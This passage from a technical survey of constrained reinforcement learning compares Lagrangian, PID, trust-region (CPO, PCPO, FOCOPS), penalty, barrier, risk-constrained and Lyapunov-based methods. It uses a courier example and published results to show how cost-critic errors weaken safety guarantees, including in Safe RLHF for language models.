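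Other guarantees for function approximation are weaker still. *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2023) shows that the two algorithms reach a point where the gradient of the Lagrangian is almost zero, which may not be the best policy. The theory therefore supports the loop as a way to approach a solution, but guarantees little about any particular policy along the way.

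### Two places where the cost estimate enters

The loop uses cost estimates in step 3 to determine which actions become less likely, and in step 4 to determine whether λ rises or falls. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the second use tolerates less error, because it compares the cost with an absolute limit. If the true cost is just above the limit and the estimate is just below it, λ falls when it should rise.

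Algorithms differ in how much step 3 depends on the critic. PPO-Lagrangian builds on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an on-policy method that limits how much one update can change action probabilities. PPO-Lagrangian usually computes the cost advantage from a mixture of recorded costs and the critic's estimates. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) sets the mixing coefficient to 0.95, so the calculation uses recorded costs for an average of 20 steps and the critic's estimate for the rest of the episode.

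SAC-Lagrangian builds on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy method that also rewards the policy for keeping its choices random. SAC-Lagrangian trains the policy to raise Q(s, a) − λQᶜ(s, a) at states from the replay buffer. Recorded costs influence the policy only through the training of the cost critic, Qᶜ.

In OmniSafe's source code, PPO-Lagrangian performs step 4 by updating λ from the measured costs of episodes, before it updates the policy and the critics. The Lagrangian versions of three off-policy algorithms, SAC, TD3 and DDPG, also use the average measured episode cost to adjust λ, starting after a warm-up period. They use the cost critic only to train the policy.

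RCPO also updates λ from sampled costs. To guide the policy, it trains a single critic to predict the discounted value of r − λc. It uses a discounted cost because its constraint can be an average over an episode, which does not satisfy the Bellman equation, so a critic could not learn it in the usual way. The critic's targets change whenever λ changes, so Stooke and colleagues keep separate critics for reward and cost.

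By contrast, the off-policy formulation that Wu and colleagues analyse uses the critic's estimate in both steps. Algorithms described as "SAC with a Lagrange multiplier" can therefore depend on the critic to very different degrees, and a paper's general description may not be enough to tell them apart.

| Algorithm | Cost information in the policy update | Cost information in the multiplier update |
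|---|---|---|
| *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* | one critic for r − λc | sampled costs |
| PPO-Lagrangian in OmniSafe | recorded costs and cost critic | measured episode costs |
| SAC, TD3 and DDPG with a Lagrangian in OmniSafe | cost critic | measured episode costs |
| PID Lagrangian of Stooke and colleagues | recorded costs and cost critic | measured episode costs |
| Off-policy formulation of Wu and colleagues | cost critic | cost critic |
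| NPG-PD with exact evaluation (Ding and colleagues) | exact advantages | exact expected cost |

Suppose the courier's critic estimates the cost of the fast route as 0.2 instead of 1, and both steps use the critic. The estimate is 0.05 below the budget, so λ stays at 0. The courier takes the fast route every time, and the true cost is four times the budget. Further multiplier updates won't correct this unless the critic changes.

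If λ is set from measured costs, the same critic does less damage. In the policy update, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.2λ, so λ has to pass 20 before the slow route is better. Each fast trip still raises λ by 0.75, so the courier changes route after 27 trips. The critic's error makes the violation last more than four times as long, but λ eventually grows large enough to offset it.

This correction works only if the critic ranks the actions correctly. If the critic gives both routes a cost of 0, no penalty can make the slow route better, and λ grows without limit while the courier keeps taking the fast one.

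Measured costs are available only after the episodes end, so they cannot prevent the violations they reveal. They are also noisy. The erratic robot from the previous section would have no bad episodes in almost half of all batches of thirty, and λ would fall after each such batch. But given enough episodes, the average measured cost is correct for the policy that produced it, whereas a critic can overestimate or underestimate costs for a long time. A later section examines how large the critic's errors are in SAC-Lagrangian.

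The budget also has to use the same measure of cost as Ĵᶜ. OmniSafe and Stooke et al. use the total cost of whole episodes, while a critic usually estimates discounted costs.

### PID control of the multiplier

The lag in the courier example is a familiar problem in control engineering. A thermostat that responds only to the accumulated error continues to heat after the room has reached the right temperature, because it takes time for the accumulated error to fall again. The standard multiplier update behaves in the same way, since λ is a running sum of past gaps between cost and budget. Stooke and colleagues replace it with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

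λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Δ is the current gap between cost and budget, and K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of the three terms.

- The proportional term, K_P Δ, responds to the current gap. It raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the budget and lowers it as soon as the cost falls.
- The integral term uses I, the running sum of the gaps, which cannot fall below 0. On its own it is the standard update. It removes violations that persist, because I grows for as long as the cost remains too high.
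- The derivative term uses ∂, the increase in cost since the previous round, or 0 if the cost fell. It can raise λ while the cost is still within the budget, if the cost is climbing towards it.

A simplified courier shows why the proportional term reduces oscillation. Suppose the probability p of the fast route changes continuously at the rate a(4 − λ), where a is a positive constant. If λ changes at the rate K_I(p − 0.25), as in the standard update, the acceleration of p is

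p″ = −aK_I (p − 0.25)

This is the equation of a spring without friction, so p swings around 0.25 without ever settling. The multiplier is highest a quarter of a cycle after the cost. Stooke and colleagues observed the same delay in a run with a simulated four-legged robot. Adding the proportional term gives

p″ = −aK_I (p − 0.25) − aK_P p′

The new term opposes the movement of p, as friction would, so the swings die out. In a general problem, the curvature of the reward and cost functions can also damp the swings. The courier's return and cost are linear in p, so here all the damping comes from the controller.

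In Safety Gym, the standard update oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most of the environments that Stooke and colleagues tried. On one task with the four-legged robot, raising K_I made the swings smaller and shorter but eventually reduced the return. On another task, with K_I = 0.1, the multiplier jumped from one extreme to the other, which left the agent few rounds to learn the task. Adding a proportional term with K_P of 0.25 or 1 damped most of the swings and kept returns high over a wide range of K_I.

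Safety during training was measured by adding up the overruns across all rounds, without letting cautious rounds offset them. Proportional control did better on this measure in all four environments of the comparison as long as the integral coefficient K_I was below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated. In a separate test with a budget of 200, the derivative term removed the overshoot that remained under both the standard and the proportional-integral controller. The improvements are substantial, but each point in the comparison is an average over only four runs, and the coefficients were chosen by hand. The agent also had to incur some costs before the controller could respond.

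Later experiments are less favourable to the PID controller. Spoor and colleagues compared it with the standard update on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, using two cost limits per task and ten runs per setting. Neither was consistently better. The standard update's average cost at the end of training met the limit in 12 of the 16 settings, and the PID controller's did in 9. On one navigation task with a limit of 10, the PID controller ended with a cost of 27.5 and a return of 22.3, while the standard update ended with a cost of 9.1 and a return of 6.6.

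The comparison may reflect the chosen coefficients more than PID control itself. Spoor and colleagues tested one configuration, with K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and no derivative term. At that setting, an overrun of 17 adds only 0.0017 to the integral term per update, and each run had about 1,750 updates. The proportional coefficient is also at least 2,500 times smaller than the values that damped the swings in Stooke and colleagues' experiments, although the two programs may scale costs differently. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that testing a wider range of coefficients would be informative.

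*CSPO* notes that PID control adds hyperparameters to tune. *LOCU* (2026) tried several settings on a task with multiple constraints and found that only a narrow range of settings, including K_I = 0.001, followed the limits fairly steadily. Stooke and colleagues reduce sensitivity to reward scale by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. On a simple navigation task, their learning curves stayed almost identical when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1 or 10.

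*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller, which estimates the disturbances acting on the cost and compensates for them. The standard and PID updates are special cases of this controller. The paper reports less oscillation, but only in simulation.

Multipliers are also unstable in off-policy methods. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that the learning curves of an off-policy Lagrangian method depended strongly on the multiplier's learning rate, and that this effect was stronger in a method that trains a network to output a different multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes part of this instability to generalisation, because the high penalty that the network learns for a hazard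 can spread to safe states nearby.

A better controller only makes λ follow its input more closely. If that input is a critic's estimate of 0.2 for the courier's fast route, the estimated gap is negative and constant, so the proportional and integral terms leave λ at 0. The derivative term responds at most to the initial rise in the estimate.

### Language models with a learned cost

Developers have applied the same loop to language models. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of responses, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. The cost model outputs a positive number for harmful responses and a negative number for harmless ones. A Lagrangian version of PPO then raised the average reward while the multiplier held down the average cost.

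This method adjusts the multiplier λ using the cost model's scores for responses the language model has produced, much as OmniSafe adjusts it using measured episode costs. But a network estimates even the cost of a finished response here, whereas the simulator in Safety Gym supplies the true cost of every step. If the cost model gives some kind of harmful response a score of −1 when it should be +1, collecting more responses makes the average score more precise but does not correct the error, and λ may fall when it should rise. Training can also push the language model towards such responses, because they earn reward without a penalty.

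Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, also train separate reward and cost models. They optimise the language model under a pessimistic version of the constraint and apply a statistical safety test before accepting the result. The test accounts for the chance that a limited sample of responses makes the model look safer than it is. But if the learned cost model supplies the scores, passing the test shows only that the average score is low enough, and the test can still miss harms that the cost model fails to recognise.

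## Methods that keep each policy update within the constraint

A multiplier rises only after the agent has run a policy that exceeds the budget. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, is designed to avoid the overrun by predicting the cost of the next policy before the agent runs it. At each update, CPO searches policies close to the current one and, from those with a predicted cost within the budget, picks the one with the highest predicted return. The agent only has data from the current policy, so the method depends on how well that data predicts the cost of a slightly different policy.

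### Predicting the cost of the next policy

CPO starts from an exact identity, the performance-difference identity, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. For a current policy π and a new policy π′:

Jᶜ(π′) = Jᶜ(π) + E[ Aᶜ(s, a) ] / (1 − γ)

Aᶜ is the cost advantage under the old policy. The expectation is over the states the new policy visits, with later visits discounted, and the actions it takes there. Dividing by 1 − γ turns an average per step into a total. The identity sums, over the new policy's whole path, how much more each action costs than the old policy's average choice in the same state.

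The agent cannot compute this sum because it has not yet seen which states the new policy visits. CPO instead uses the states in its current batch and changes only the action probabilities. The resulting prediction is called the surrogate cost.

Suppose a robot takes a shortcut with probability 0.2 and, at a hazard on the shortcut, drives straight across with probability 0.2, at a cost of 1. Ignoring discounting, its expected cost is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If both probabilities rise to 0.4, the true cost is 0.16. The surrogate adds the effects of the two changes separately:

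- Taking the shortcut more often adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, because a trip along it costs 0.2 on average under the old policy.
- Crossing more often also adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, because the robot reached the hazard in only a fifth of the old episodes.

The surrogate is therefore 0.12. It is 0.04 too low because it omits the increase in the robot's chance of crossing on the extra visits to the hazard. If both probabilities rise only to 0.3, the true cost is 0.09 and the surrogate is 0.08. Halving the change cuts the error to a quarter, so the surrogate is accurate for small enough steps.

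CPO keeps the steps small with a trust region, which limits the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old policies to a constant δ. KL divergence measures how much the policies' action probabilities differ. With δ = 0.01, a robot that crosses with probability 0.2 can raise this to about 0.26 in one update, if the divergence is the same in every state. The full update problem is to maximise the predicted return while keeping the surrogate cost within d and the average divergence within δ.

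### Computing the update

A neural network has too many parameters to solve this problem directly, so CPO approximates it near the current policy. Let x be the change in the parameters, g the gradient of the predicted return, b the gradient of the surrogate cost, and Δ = Jᶜ(π) − d the current overrun, which is negative if the policy is within its budget. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. The approximate problem is:

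maximise gᵀx subject to Δ + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

The return and the cost are now linear in x, and the divergence is quadratic. The trust region is therefore an ellipsoid around the current parameters, and the budget cuts through it along a plane. With one constraint, the problem has a closed-form solution in the direction H⁻¹(g − νb), where ν is a Lagrange multiplier. CPO calculates ν from scratch for every update, whereas a primal-dual method carries its multiplier from one round to the next. H has as many rows as the network has parameters, so instead of inverting it, CPO approximates the products with H⁻¹ iteratively, using the conjugate gradient method.

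A step computed from the approximations can break one of the original limits. A line search therefore checks the surrogate cost and the divergence on the batch, and shortens the step until both are acceptable. This check reuses the batch and cost advantages that produced the step, so it detects linearisation errors but not errors in the critic.

Sometimes no step in the trust region brings the predicted cost within the budget. This happens when the overrun exceeds √(2δ·bᵀH⁻¹b), the largest reduction possible under the linear model. CPO then takes a recovery step, which does not use the reward and moves the policy to the edge of the trust region in the direction that lowers the cost fastest.

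The courier from earlier sections illustrates both kinds of step. Suppose the courier knows all costs exactly and starts with probability p = 0.5 of taking the fast route, twice the budget of 0.25. With δ = 0.01, the first update can lower p by only about 0.07. Three recovery steps take p to about 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, and the fourth update reaches 0.25. The probability then stays there, because raising it would break the constraint and lowering it would reduce the return. A courier who started below 0.25 would raise p to the budget without exceeding it. The courier with a running multiplier also knew the costs exactly, but first exceeded the budget by a total of 4.5 and then cycled forever.

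### The worst-case bound

The surrogate ignores how the new policy changes which states the agent visits. Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting error using ε, the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage.

1. The error is at most ε/(1 − γ) times the total difference between the two policies' state distributions.
2. That difference is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation distance between their action probabilities.
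3. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation distance is at most √(δ/2) if the average KL divergence is at most δ.

Multiplying these together gives the worst-case cost after one update:

Jᶜ(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is 0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001 ≈ 140. The usual budget in Safety Gym is 25, which gives a bound of about 165. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound doesn't rule out any policy. The same is true if the budget is converted to its discounted equivalent of about 2.5, which gives a bound of about 142.5.

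The value of ε is not pessimistic. In the first section's example, the robot at the edge of the hazard has cost advantages of about 2.38 for crossing and −0.60 for going round. Raising its probability of crossing from 0.2 to 0.26 gives an expected cost advantage of between 0.17 and 0.18 in that state alone. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments. With that γ, the same δ and ε permit an excess of about 563, while their cost limits were between 0.1 and 10.

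A smaller trust region tightens the bound. Because ε also shrinks with the step size, roughly in proportion to √δ, the excess falls in proportion to δ. Reducing it from 140 to 2.5 requires a δ of about 0.0002 and steps about seven times smaller. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that is certain to satisfy the constraint because it allows for the worst-case error. They chose the trust region instead because that update would take very small steps when γ is close to 1. In the abstract, they accordingly promise "near-constraint satisfaction" at each iteration, which is more accurate than their later statement that the method guarantees satisfaction throughout training.

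*ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024) replaces the discounted total with the long-run average cost per step, partly because discounting favors policies that are safe only in the short term. CPO's bound becomes infinite as γ approaches 1, so *ACPO* derives a new bound that replaces the powers of 1/(1 − γ) with a constant measuring how slowly the effect of the starting state fades. If it fades over about 100 steps, the constant is about 10, and with δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1 the bound permits an excess of 0.14 per step. This does exclude some policies, but it is still more than five times the Safety Gym budget of 0.025 per step. The constant is also a maximum over all policies, which an agent that is still learning the environment does not know.

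### What the bound takes for granted

Even this loose bound assumes that the update uses the true cost advantage for every state and action and the true cost of the current policy, and that the update problem has a solution. A solution always exists when the current policy is feasible, because leaving the policy unchanged satisfies both limits. If the current policy is infeasible, the only option may be the recovery step, which the bound does not cover.

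The cost advantage is the first of these to fail when training starts. A cost critic with random weights outputs numbers unrelated to cost, and its first batch covers only the states that an untrained policy reaches. Achiam and colleagues found that relying on recorded costs instead of the critic's estimates of later costs worked for the simplest robot, but for the more complex ones it greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient and led to unsafe steps. For those robots they therefore set the mixing coefficient to 0.5, which uses recorded costs for an average of two steps and the critic after that. They do not explain how the overestimate made steps unsafe, but the courier example suggests one explanation. If the estimated gradient at p = 0.5 is twice as steep as the true one, lowering p to 0.375 appears to remove the whole overrun but removes only half.

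The current cost is easier to estimate because the agent can average it over the batch. This average is reliable when every episode incurs some cost, but it can be badly wrong when harm is rare, as with the erratic robot.

Whether the first policy is feasible depends on the task. A robot that twitches in place in a safe area stays within its budget, but one that stumbles among hazards may exceed it. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) gives random initialisation as one reason a policy may violate its constraint.

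Critic errors affect CPO differently from a multiplier. If the critic's error is the same everywhere, it almost cancels in the advantage, and the measured cost of the current policy corrects the overall level. Errors in the differences between actions remain. Suppose the courier's critic again estimates the cost of the fast route as 0.2 instead of 1. At p = 0.2, the courier has 0.05 of the budget left, so by the critic's estimates p could rise by 0.25. The trust region stops it at about 0.26, which is already over budget. The next batch reveals the overrun, and p falls. It then swings between about 0.2 and 0.28, exceeding the budget after every second update. These overruns are small because δ limits each step and the measured cost reverses it. In the off-policy formulation of the previous section, which also takes the level of cost from the critic, the same error led the courier to take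 the fast route every time.

If the critic gives both routes a cost of 0, the gradient b is zero, so the recovery step has no direction and CPO cannot correct the overrun until the critic changes. MICE, covered in a later section, keeps the form of CPO's update but corrects the cost estimate.

### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. One was the circular run with a narrow safe region that they also used to compare fixed penalties. In the other, robots received a reward of 10 for each apple they collected and a cost of 1 for each bomb they failed to avoid. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, and the researchers reported results for five of the six combinations of robot and task. Each update used 50,000 or 100,000 steps. The cost limits in the circle task were 5 for the point mass and 10 for the other two robots, and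 those in the apple task were 0.1 for the point mass and 0.2 for the ant.

The experiments mainly compared CPO with a primal-dual method that used the same trust-region steps and the better of two learning rates for the multiplier. Each method ran ten times per task, or five times for the point mass. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in all five combinations of agent and task, and almost exactly at the limit for the point mass. The primal-dual method usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. In the ant's circle task, it stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. In the point-mass tasks, a starting multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations but could reduce the reward substantially.

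In four of the five combinations, however, CPO constrained the true cost plus a second network's estimate of the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. The main learning curves also show this larger cost. Because a probability is never negative, holding the larger cost at the limit leaves a safety margin on the true cost. In a separate comparison based on the true cost, CPO without the added term came close to the limit but did not always stay within it, and adding the term removed almost all of the remaining violations. The good results therefore depend partly on a margin that comes from another learned estimate.

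### Other ways to take the step

Later methods keep the surrogate cost or the trust region and change how the policy moves.

Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO), developed by Yang and colleagues, first takes a trust-region step for the reward alone, then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the budget. It needs no line search or separate recovery rule. From p = 0.5, the courier would reach 0.25 in one update instead of four, because the projection can leave the trust region.

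The longer step weakens the guarantee when the policy is infeasible. For a feasible policy, PCPO has the same bound as CPO. For an infeasible one, δ in the bound becomes δ + Δ²/(2bᵀH⁻¹b). For the courier at p = 0.5, this raises the value from 0.01 to 0.135 and makes the permitted excess 3.7 times as large. The projection uses the measured cost for Δ and the cost advantages for b. If the critic estimated a cost of 0.2 for the fast route, the formula would give a fall of 1.25 in p, and the courier would switch at once to taking the slow route every time.

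In tests on two robot tasks and two traffic tasks, Yang and colleagues report 3.5 times fewer violations than earlier methods and about 15% more reward. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, reply that PCPO's published results do not consistently beat CPO's. Their own method, FOCOPS, avoids the matrix H. It first solves the update problem as if the policy could take any form, which gives:

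π\*(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( ( A(s, a) − νAᶜ(s, a) ) / τ )

Here ν is the weight on cost, and τ is a temperature that controls how far the policy moves. FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate π\*, ignoring states where the policy has already moved too far. It is called "first-order" because it needs only first derivatives. Zhang and colleagues say that FOCOPS eliminates two of CPO's three sources of error, the local approximation of the problem and the approximate inversion of H, but still has sampling error.

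In theory, FOCOPS solves for τ and ν at each update. In practice, this takes too much computation, so the implementation fixes τ and raises or lowers ν according to the gap between the measured cost and the budget. This is the multiplier update from the previous section, and it has the same lag. The cost critic supplies Aᶜ in the exponent, so underestimating the difference between the courier's routes delays the correction but does not prevent it.

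*CUP* (2022) and its later version, *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), combine the two ideas. They improve the reward first and then project, as PCPO does, but with first-order steps. Earlier bounds assumed the exact advantage, but most implementations use generalised advantage estimates, which mix recorded rewards or costs with critic outputs. Both papers extend the bounds to these estimates. This brings the theory closer to the code, but the projection still relies on the critic to predict how the cost will change.

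*CRPO* (2020) uses no multiplier. It improves the reward while the estimated cost is acceptable and reduces the cost when it is not. With function approximation, the paper proves that the violation shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, compared with 1/T^¼ for its primal-dual benchmark. At these rates, cutting the violation to a tenth would take 100 times as many rounds with CRPO and 10,000 times as many with the benchmark. Because the switch depends on the estimated cost, the algorithm keeps optimizing reward if a critic's estimate stays below the limit while the true cost is above it.

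### Penalties and barriers

*P3O*, the method of *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), subtracts a penalty from the objective of PPO. The penalty is zero while the surrogate cost is within the budget and then grows in proportion to the overrun, with a fixed coefficient κ. For the courier, the objective is:

6 + 4p − κ·max(0, p − 0.25)

With κ = 5, the objective rises at a rate of 4 up to the budget and falls at a rate of 1 beyond it, so p = 0.25 is the only maximum. A fixed penalty on all cost cannot make the budget the only maximum, but a penalty on just the cost above the budget does so if κ is larger than the optimal multiplier, which is 4 here. An engineer does not know that multiplier in advance, although the paper reports stable learning over a wide range of κ. It also shows that κ must stay finite to control the approximation error.

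A fixed κ offers less protection against a wrong critic than an adjustable multiplier. In P3O, the measured cost determines when the penalty applies, but the critic's cost advantages determine how steeply it rises. If the critic estimates a cost of 0.2 for the fast route and κ = 5, the penalty rises at a rate of only 1, while the reward rises at a rate of 4. The courier therefore keeps shifting toward the fast route, however large the measured overrun becomes. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) trains a walking robot with a version of P3O that rescales the cost advantages in each batch to a common mean and spread. Rescaling makes κ easier to set for several costs at once, but it cannot correct a critic that ranks actions wrongly.

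*IPO* (2019) instead uses a logarithmic barrier to keep the policy within the budget. It adds the term log(d − Ĵᶜ)/t to PPO's objective, and this term falls towards minus infinity as the estimated cost Ĵᶜ approaches the limit d. A larger constant t lets the policy come closer to the limit. With t = 20, the courier's best choice is p = 0.2375, and with t = 50 it is 0.245. In both cases the courier gives up a little reward and stays slightly under budget. The logarithm is undefined for a policy over the budget, so the method needs a feasible start or some other rule for getting back within it. If the estimated cost is too low, the barrier can allow policies whose true cost exceeds the limit.

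*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that the choice of penalty largely determines how the resulting policy behaves. It proposes a term that rewards the agent for low cost inside the safe region and gradually becomes a penalty as the agent crosses the limit. *CSPO* keeps a multiplier but adds a temporary correction during violations. The correction is larger where the cost responds weakly to the policy's parameters, which happens to help with the courier's flat critic, whose gradient is too small. But the implementation caps and smooths the correction, which limits this effect.

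### How CPO fared later

*CSPO* cites the Safety Gym benchmark of Ray and colleagues as evidence that simpler first-order methods can match or beat trust-region methods such as CPO. Joshua Achiam worked on both CPO and the benchmark, so this unfavourable result is easier to trust than one from a competitor. Most other comparisons come from the inventors of rival methods. Zhang and colleagues report better performance than CPO on robot locomotion, and Agnihotri and colleagues report that ACPO outperforms both CPO and PCPO on long-run average objectives. These results are consistently unfavourable to CPO, but each team chose its own tasks and settings. They also fit Zhang and colleagues' criticism that CPO's approximation errors often produce infeasible updates, after which it needs further steps to recover.

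### Constraining more than the mean

All these methods limit the average cost, so the erratic robot, with its rare episodes of very high cost, would satisfy their constraints. *TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) applies the trust-region approach to the conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst episodes. It needs the variance of an episode's cost as well as the mean, so it trains an additional value function for the squared cost. It then calculates the conditional value at risk from the mean and variance by assuming that the cost is normally distributed.

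Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid that assumption. Their method, Canary, aims to keep the probability that an episode's cost C exceeds a limit ℓ at or below a threshold q. Cantelli's inequality bounds this probability for any distribution with mean μ and variance σ², if μ is below ℓ:

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / ( σ² + (ℓ − μ)² )

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most q gives the constraint:

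(1/q − 1)·σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)²

For q = 0.02, the factor 1/q − 1 is 49, so the mean must lie at least seven standard deviations below the limit. This requirement is strict, even though no bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter for all distributions. The erratic robot has a standard deviation of about 156 and exceeds a cost of 100 in only 2.5% of episodes. If the allowed probability were 5%, the robot would satisfy the original constraint, but the Cantelli version would require a mean 680 below the limit, which is impossible.

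Canary has to estimate the expected squared cost of an episode, E[C²], and a second advantage function that predicts how each action changes it. A critic can learn only quantities that add up step by step, so Tangri and Calliess split the square into one term per step. Without discounting, a step with cost c contributes c² + 2yc, where y is the cost so far in the episode. Three steps that cost 1 each contribute 1, 3 and 5, which sum to 3² = 9. The same cost therefore contributes more late in a costly episode, so the critic needs y as an additional input. With discounting, it also needs the current discount factor.

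The variance is a difference between two estimates, E[C²] − μ², so it is sensitive to error in either one. If episodes have a mean cost of 25 and a standard deviation of 5, then E[C²] is 650 and μ² is 625. If separate networks estimated these two terms, underestimating E[C²] by 4% would make the estimated variance negative. Canary avoids this failure by computing the current constraint value from its batch of episodes, but it uses critics to predict the effect of an update.

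The update follows CPO, with an additional limit on the mean. If no step in the trust region can bring the predicted mean below ℓ, Canary lowers the mean. If the mean limit can be met but the Cantelli constraint cannot, it reduces the violation of that constraint. Otherwise it tries to increase reward within both limits. The paper extends CPO's worst-case bound to this update and acknowledges that the bound does not account for errors in estimating costs and advantages. The bound also grows without limit as the cost discount factor approaches 1, so it gives no guarantee for the experiments, which use undiscounted costs.

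Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with several other methods on an ant with a limited battery, a navigation task and a frozen lake on a 4 × 4 grid. They ran each method 30 times with q = 0.02. CPO received a cost of 1 for each episode over the limit and 0 for the rest, so the comparison tests it on a chance constraint rather than its usual budget. CVaR-CPO is a trust-region method that limits the conditional value at risk. The table shows averages over the second half of training.

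| Task | Method | Probability of exceeding the limit | Runs at or below 0.02 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, limit 150 | Canary | 0.002 | 100% | 81 |
| | CPO | 0.030 | 0% | 203 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 0.038 | 0% | 123 |
| Navigation, limit 100 | Canary | 0.011 | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CPO | 0.060 | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 0.015 | 87% | 6.4 |
| Frozen lake, limit 5.5 | Canary | 0.016 | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CPO | 0.041 | 7% | 0.96 |
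| | CVaR-CPO | 0.020 | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary had the lowest probability of exceeding the limit in every task and also the lowest return of the three methods. On navigation, CVaR-CPO stayed within the limit in as many runs as Canary and had a higher return.

Part of Canary's advantage is that it can learn from more episodes. With a threshold of 2%, a batch of thirty episodes contains fewer than one violation on average, which gives CPO almost nothing to learn from. The mean and the expected square use every episode that incurs any cost, so a strict threshold does not make them noisier. This helps only when most episodes have some cost, so the advantage disappears for the erratic robot, which incurs none in 97.5% of episodes.

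The strictness of the inequality accounts for much of the rest. In every run on the ant and navigation tasks, Canary settled on a policy that still broke the Cantelli constraint, but most of those runs were within the 2% threshold because the inequality overstates the risk. This overestimate compensated for the errors, whatever their source. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would have understated the risk. For the ant, it predicts a probability of exceeding the limit about two million times smaller than the one Tangri and Calliess measured, which counts against Kim and Oh's assumption.

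## Methods that screen individual actions with a learned safety critic

Multipliers and trust regions act on the policy only during updates, so between updates the agent takes whatever action the policy selects, even if the cost critic estimates a very high cost for it. A third family of methods uses a cost estimate at every step to change or replace an action before the agent takes it. If the estimate is accurate, the robot at the edge of the hazard can learn to go around it without first driving in.

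### A cost allowance for every state

To screen actions against a budget for the whole episode, an agent needs to know how much of the budget it may use now. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) derives this amount from a Lyapunov function. Control engineers prove that a system is stable by finding such a function, a quantity like energy that never increases. Here it is an allowance L(s), the most cost the agent may expect between state s and the end of the episode.

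The construction needs a baseline policy that is already feasible. The allowance at the start must be at most d, and the baseline must satisfy this condition in every state:

E[ c + L(s′) ] ≤ L(s)

As in McMahan's algorithm, the expected sum of the step's cost and the next state's allowance must not exceed the current allowance. Any other policy that meets this condition in every state is also feasible, because each step's expected cost is subtracted from an allowance that began at d or less. The agent can therefore choose its action in one state without working out what it will do in the others.

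Chow and colleagues compute L by adding the unused part of the budget to the baseline's expected future cost. In a simple version, they divide the unused budget equally over the expected number of steps. Suppose the courier makes two deliveries a day with a budget of 0.5, and the baseline takes the fast route with probability 0.1 each time. The baseline's expected cost is 0.2, which leaves 0.3 unused, or 0.15 per delivery. L is then 0.5 before the first delivery and 0.25 before the second. The condition is p + 0.25 ≤ 0.5 at the first delivery and p ≤ 0.25 at the second, so the courier may raise p to 0.25 at both. The new policy becomes the next baseline.

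With exact values, every policy in this sequence is feasible and the return never falls. Chow and colleagues guarantee the best feasible policy only if the baseline is already close to it, which is hard to check. The courier can get stuck. If the first fast route gave far more reward than the second, the best plan would be to take it half the time and never take the second. But once p is 0.25 at both deliveries, no budget is left to share out, so the allowances stay at 0.5 and 0.25 and the courier cannot reach that plan.

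In large problems, neural networks estimate the baseline's future cost and the number of steps left, and the algorithm builds L from their outputs. Chow and colleagues expect the safety property to carry over if these approximations have low errors. Suppose the courier's critic again estimates the cost of the fast route as 0.2 instead of 1. The baseline appears to cost 0.04, which leaves 0.46 of the budget, or 0.23 per delivery. Raising p from 0.1 to 1 appears to add only 0.18 per delivery, so the courier takes the fast route every time, at four times the budget. The error makes the unused budget look too large and the added cost of the fast route look too small. The critic estimates the new policy's cost as 0.4, which is within the budget, so the next round does not detect the overrun. Chow and colleagues suggest mixing each new policy with the old one for stability, but this would only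 slow the courier's move towards the fast route.

### The linear safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, limit a measured quantity at every step, such as a temperature or a position, instead of a cumulative cost. A small neural network learns how sensitive the quantity is to each component of the action. If the current value is z and the network outputs the sensitivities g(s), the predicted next value is:

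z′ ≈ z + g(s)ᵀa

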